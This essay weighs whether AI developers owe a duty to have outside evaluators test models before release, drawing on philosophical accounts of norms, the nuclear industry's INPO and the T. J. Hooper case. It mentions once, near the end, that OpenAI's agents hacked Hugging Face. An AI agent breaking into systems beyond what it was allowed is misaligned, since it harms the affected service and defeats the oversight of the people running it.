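Imagine an industry in which most developers have outside evaluators test each new model before release. Most of them also believe that every developer should do this, and know that the others believe it. Four companies in this industry differ in what they have said or in what their rivals are doing:

- Alder has announced, "We will have outside evaluators test each new model before we release it."
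- Birch has said that developers should do this, but has said nothing about its own models.
- Cedar has signed nothing and said nothing.
- Larch made the same announcement as Alder, but its case comes two years later, when most of its rivals have stopped using evaluators.

The table shows whether each company has an obligation to use outside evaluators.

| Account | Alder ("we will") | Birch ("developers should") | Cedar (signed nothing) | Larch (rivals have stopped) |
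|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is enough (Harman's version) | Yes, if it meant what it said | Only if it also intends to use them | Only if it shares the intention | No, once the others have given up the intention |
| Triggering | Yes, to people who rely on it | Yes, if it lets people assume that it uses them | Yes, if skipping the tests would endanger or mislead people | Yes, to people who still rely on it or whom it would endanger |
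| Fair play | Yes | Yes, if it takes the benefits of others' testing | Yes, if it takes those benefits | Not once the burden is unfair |
| Fair share | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it should help to revive the norm |
| Need for a shared rule (Scanlon) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has a better reason than convenience | No, if its rivals no longer accept the rule |
| Value of being bound (Owens) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
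| Promise | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the promise was conditional |
| Joint commitment (not a moral obligation) | Only if it spoke jointly with others | Only if it spoke jointly with others | No | If it spoke jointly, until the parties cancel together |
| Agency respect | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless complying costs it too much | Only if the norm's supporters are still committed |
| Mutual accountability | If it has shown that it will hold others to the norm | If it has shown that it will hold others to the norm | No, if it has never held anyone to the norm | No |

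Alder is the easiest case because it made a promise, but it is less clear whom it promised. A hospital that bought Alder's model because of the announcement clearly has a claim, and a government that put off legislation perhaps has one too. Scanlon would say that Alder set out to assure them and succeeded, and Murphy would say that they relied on its word. Most of the public never heard the announcement, and nobody can release Alder on the public's behalf. Publishing a new policy would therefore give people notice but not free Alder from the old promise.

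The wording of a promise can also limit it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the second group of signatories agreed to, records that the companies intend their commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. A change of president therefore did not end them. But where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company had already made, so a signatory could skip outside testing of a cheaper, weaker model without breaking its promise.

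Fair play gives Alder a further reason to test. Spending three weeks on testing puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its rivals do the same, so Alder benefits from their restraint. Monti's account gives Alder no additional reason unless it has shown it is ready to criticise others, because a company that only describes its own plans has not held anyone to a norm.

Birch can truthfully say that it never promised to use evaluators, but on Gilbert's account it may still have an obligation. She holds that a group has a rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting, as a body, that each of them is to do a certain thing. The six company heads who signed the September 2026 accord said together that they "believe each company should" have an external auditor, which is very close to her formula. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says a lawyer would strike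 those words from an agreement, but they may be what a joint commitment to a rule looks like. The other signatories would then have standing to rebuke Birch if it had no auditor, though the public would not, because it is not a party to the commitment. If Birch had only given its own opinion in an interview, there would be no joint commitment.

On Monti's account, it matters whether Birch has called other developers to account, and on what grounds. Suppose Birch criticised a rival for releasing an untested model, saying that developers don't behave this way. Birch could hardly object if Alder then said the same to it. But a company is more likely to say that the untested model is dangerous, which is like Monti telling Ann to stop beating her dog. Birch would be appealing to the danger, and if the danger justifies its demand, Birch was accountable for avoiding that danger before it criticised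 anyone.

Birch's customers may also assume that a company that recommends outside testing uses it too. If Birch knows this and doesn't correct them, it has encouraged them to rely on tests that never took place.

Owens's account is the least informative about any of the four. In the cases that best support it, such as friendship, people want others to owe them something and not just to provide it. A patient whose doctor uses Alder's model might want to be owed safety, but mostly she wants the model to be safe.

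### The company that signed nothing

The accounts disagree most about Cedar. Harman, Gilbert and Monti require something from Cedar itself to make it a party to the norm, and Cedar has provided nothing of that kind.

On the fair play account, Cedar's silence doesn't matter if Cedar takes the benefits. Suppose evaluators publish a flaw they found in Alder's model, and Cedar's engineers read the report and fix the same flaw in their own model. Cedar has taken the benefit willingly and knowingly, like Jones taking water from his neighbours' well, so it may owe something to the companies that paid for the testing, perhaps a share of the cost. But people whom Cedar's untested model might hurt have a more serious complaint, which isn't about fairness to Cedar's competitors.

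Under Lovett's theory, Cedar has a duty to follow the norm only if the norm serves a serious collective obligation better than whatever would replace it. If developers have a collective obligation to keep their models from causing disasters, that is surely serious enough. But Cedar's duty would still depend on a forecast, as the duty to tip does. If the norm's collapse would lead Congress to require outside testing by law, the public might be safer without the norm, in which case Cedar would have no duty to follow it. This is awkward because Cedar's model would be just as dangerous until the law took effect.

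Scanlon's principle binds Cedar if developers need some rule about testing and nobody could reasonably reject this one. Cedar then may not break the rule merely for convenience. If Cedar breaks it because it distrusts commercial evaluators, and instead gives a government laboratory three months with each model, it has a better reason than convenience.

On a triggering account, Cedar's obligations depend on who would suffer. If buyers assume that every major model has had outside tests, Cedar should either have its models tested or tell buyers that it hasn't. A clear notice would be enough for buyers, since they could buy from someone else. It would do nothing for the residents of a town if a criminal used Cedar's model to attack their water supply. They were never Cedar's customers, and Cedar's duty not to endanger them does not depend on what other developers do.

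### The company whose rivals have stopped

Larch promised without conditions, so its rivals' behaviour does not release it. Its position would be different if it had said from the start that it would use evaluators only as long as the others did. Some companies' safety frameworks include clauses like this for their safeguards. A company that adds the clause after its rivals defect is asking to be released from a promise it has already made.

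In 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training. The AI Monitor, in *The Voluntary Brake*, took this as evidence that a stopping rule controlled by the company itself can become negotiable once rivals press ahead. Whether such a revision breaks a promise depends partly on what people had reason to expect. Anthropic had revised its policy several times before, so readers knew that it could change, but they may still have thought that this commitment would stay.

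Larch's obligation from fair play weakens as its rivals stop complying. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes such commitments as a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that ignores safety moves faster, spends less and may take its rivals' customers. Larch owes nothing to companies that do this. But it can't limit the benefits of its testing to the companies that still comply, so whether fair play still obliges it to test depends on whether those companies do enough for Larch to make its share of the burden fair.

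For Scanlon and Valentini, it matters what Larch's rivals still believe. The rivals may say that they accept the norm and have merely paused testing because of competition. But a developer whose support for testing vanishes whenever a competitor gets ahead lacks the robust intention that Valentini requires. On Monti's and Lovett's accounts, the norm has lapsed, although Lovett could say that the developers still have a collective duty to restore it.

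### What the companies actually accept

The imaginary developers so far have all accepted the same norm, but real companies can agree on the words and mean different things. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, mostly researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations. It welcomes calls by AI companies to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies, and cites posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella.

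The letter then lists what would make such an arrangement credible. AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the evaluating organisations. Payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluators must have full editorial control. Each company should use several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

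Someone could accept that companies should embed evaluators without accepting any of these conditions. That norm leaves almost everything about the evaluation open, while the letter proposes a much more specific one. Even a company that has said it will embed evaluators may have committed itself to little. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

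Suppose one developer believes that outsiders should test a model before release and that the findings should be published. A second agrees about the timing but believes the findings should be private, and a third thinks testing within a month after release is enough. All three accept that a developer who never lets outsiders test a model has broken the norm, but they share no rule about publishing findings or testing before release. If acceptance creates obligations, it can create only an obligation to do what all three accept, even if each developer believes the others share its own version of the norm.

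The signatories of the Seoul commitments share the norm of publishing a framework with thresholds, but each sets its own thresholds. A company that passes its own threshold and keeps going breaks its word, but it doesn't violate any limit that the whole industry accepts. A rival with a higher threshold might have done the same without breaking any promise.

Complaints are the best evidence of what people accept. If other developers would object to a developer giving its evaluators only two days with a model and forbidding them to publish, the norm requires more than its wording does. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model before publishing its test results, British parliamentarians complained. Their complaint is evidence of what they accept, but not of what other developers accept.

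Almost everyone would agree that developers should take reasonable care before they release a model. But this agreement does not decide the hard cases, just as the agreement among Dworkin's churchgoers does not decide whether a baby must take off its bonnet. Dougherty's argument about noisy parties suggests that a convention could decide some of them, if the people with claims at stake endorse it. Developers could settle how much notice evaluators get, or what form their reports take. But they can't settle how great a risk of an engineered epidemic other people must bear, because those people have not given up their claims. A legislature could do more, since the people at risk have some say in what it decides.

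There may not yet be much to endorse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards or the outcomes that clinical trials measure. AI models also change so quickly that what a pre-release audit must assess keeps changing. This leaves the duty of care vague in intermediate cases, but a developer that releases its most powerful model without any testing clearly violates it, just as a host who holds a loud party at three in the morning clearly fails to consider the neighbors.

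### Accountability without fines

Nobody will fine Alder for skipping the tests, but its promise still binds it, as most promises bind people without any penalty. The lack of penalties still matters, because Alder has less assurance that its rivals will take on the same burden and can't easily find out whether they do. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they had disclosed. If some developers quietly stop, the honest ones do more than their fair share. And if no developer ever complains about the others, it is doubtful that they accept the norm, since accepting it includes being disposed to hold others to it.

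American nuclear companies found a way to hold one another accountable without fines. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, and that December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked about 30 years later. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 studied data from the site for two weeks, then spent two weeks there. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those on loan for just one inspection could not be employees of the company being inspected.

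INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies privately and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a plant with a 5 had to shut down. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award. One chief executive said the meeting got the industry's leaders "focused on the poor performer".

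This is close to the practice Monti describes, since the people who made demands of a plant expected colleagues to make the same demands of theirs. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, some 13,000 experts took part in the reviews over the years. The inspections also made the norm more specific, because executives who could have agreed beforehand that plants should be safe now had to agree on whether a particular plant was safe.

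Plant owners faced more than embarrassment. In 1984, INPO's inspectors reported that staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing, and its concerns prompted the federal regulator to order the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. The industry's insurer also charged lower premiums to sites with good grades. A slide presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates, numerical grades and industry pressure among the things that made companies accountable.

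The commission credits INPO with helping to improve safety, and reports that the industry cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. Government inspectors were at work throughout, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. The commission insists that an industry can supplement government oversight but not replace it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

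Airlines also began with voluntary standards. Wildeford says they adopted safety practices through industry associations, and these later became the basis of federal rules. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that such associations were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. In aviation, sharing information seems to have been at least as important as peer pressure. An airline that hears about another's near miss can check its own aircraft, and one that kept its own near misses secret would be using other airlines' reports without contributing any. In Europe, the law now requires such reporting, so companies no longer depend on one another's sense of fairness for it.

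An accident at one nuclear plant could ruin every company in the industry, which is why Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. This was one of the industry's main incentives, and AI companies share it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the resulting alarm led to a White House meeting for OpenAI's competitors too. But many American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they set up INPO, so a company that closed a plant for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. Larch has no such protection, because its customers can switch in an afternoon if it delays a model for two months.

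Nuclear plants also used a few well-understood designs, whereas AI developers guard theirs as trade secrets. The commission thought such secrecy would make it harder to set up an INPO for oil companies. INPO also kept its grades from the public, which the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would not allow. Keeping the grades secret probably made the chief executives franker with one another, but people who lived near a plant could not use them to demand anything of it.

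### Whether companies are owed respect

Valentini's principle rests on respect for people, who shape their lives partly through their commitments. A company may have robust intentions, in the sense that its board adopts a policy and its staff follow it for years. But it has no life to shape, so it isn't obvious that Cedar disrespects anyone by ignoring Alder's policy.

A company could have obligations without being owed this kind of respect. *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* uses Stephen Darwall's work to argue that corporations can be moral agents if they can recognise their authority relations with other moral agents, which roughly means understanding that someone is entitled to demand something of them. A company with a board, lawyers and a complaints department plausibly can. That would be enough for it to make promises and for people to hold it accountable, as Monti's account requires,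 but it would not show that the company's commitments deserve the respect we owe to a worshipper's.

Defenders of agency respect could look to the people inside the companies. An engineer at Alder who has spent ten years on safety testing may care about the norm as much as anyone cares about removing their shoes in a temple. But a colleague who helped write Alder's policy may have done so only because the White House asked. Nobody can tell from the policy how many people at Alder are like the engineer.

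They could also look to the public. People have to live with these models whether they use them or not, and many believe that companies should have dangerous products tested. This is probably the best way to apply agency respect, because the complaint against Cedar then belongs to the people at risk rather than to Cedar's competitors. But the public's beliefs support only a thin norm, because most people have never thought about who should pay an evaluator or how long the tests should take.

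### Agreements that suit the companies

Suppose the largest developers agree that every new model needs six months of testing by an approved evaluator, which only they can afford. They might sincerely accept this norm, and it might make their models safer, but it would also protect them from smaller competitors. Or suppose they agree to keep their evaluators' findings secret, which would spare each of them embarrassment.

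These agreements are objectionable because they burden people who had no say in them. Their benefit to those who follow them is not a good objection, since queues also benefit the people in them. Small developers could reasonably reject the first rule if a cheaper test would work as well for their weaker models, and the public could reasonably reject the second. So neither agreement meets Scanlon's conditions. Simmons thinks that even conspirators can treat one another unfairly, so he might say that a developer that published its findings would wrong the others. But it is hard to believe that the developer would owe them an apology for warning people of a danger to their lives.

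A self-serving agreement can still create some obligations. In the office where junior staff have to bring cakes twice as often, they still owe an ordinary share of the cakes. If developers agree to test their models and hide the results, they can still have an obligation to one another to do the testing. A small developer's fair share may be a shorter test or a smaller fee.

It also matters who runs the checks. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought that the American Petroleum Institute should not police oil companies' safety, because it lobbied for them and had a record of opposing stronger rules. Critics have raised a similar worry about INPO, which the nuclear companies pay for. On AI, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and raises the question of who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI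 assurance and would gain if developers had to buy it.

### The tugs without radios

Cedar might say that it never agreed to use evaluators, and Larch might say that nobody else uses them any more. Neither answer excuses them if they already had a duty to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with a similar defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

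In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The two tugs' masters heard neither, because their personal radios weren't working and the tugs' owner hadn't supplied any.

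Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held that it was not a complete defense that the business had not yet generally adopted them. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt new devices. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of such dangers. The court held both the tugs' owner and the barges' owner liable, because neither the tugs nor the barges were fit for the voyage.

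The court's general statement went further than the case required, because Hand also found that there was "no custom at all" about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he said the court could conclude that those who thought radios necessary were right "and the others too slack". But later courts have relied on the broader point. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit cited the case for the rule that industry custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession's standard practice did not require it.

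These are decisions about legal liability, but the moral argument is the same. If a developer's model could help someone start an epidemic, the people who might die have a claim to reasonable precautions that does not depend on what developers have accepted. Neither Cedar's silence nor the conduct of Larch's rivals cancels that claim. The reasoning also applies to Alder, which can do everything it promised and still be negligent if the whole industry accepts two days of testing and reasonable care requires two months.

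Other companies' practices are still relevant as evidence. The company that supplied radios showed that doing so was practical. If several developers have outside evaluators test their models and still release good products on time, Cedar can't plausibly say that such testing is impossible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the practices of leading AI companies are likely to become a benchmark for the rest. Wildeford adds that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a voluntary commitment could help someone sue a company that never made one. In such a case, other developers' acceptance of testing helps show what care requires, but the obligation comes from the danger.

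Outside evaluation is not yet as clearly useful as a radio. The court could trace the loss of the barges to the missing forecasts because there was good evidence of what the masters would have done. Both said they would have sought shelter, though the court partly discounted the answer from the *Hooper*'s master because the question had called the forecast a "storm warning". If an evaluator had warned Cedar that its model was dangerous, Cedar might have released it anyway. Reasonable care therefore requires a company both to hire evaluators and to be willing to hold back a model because of what they find.
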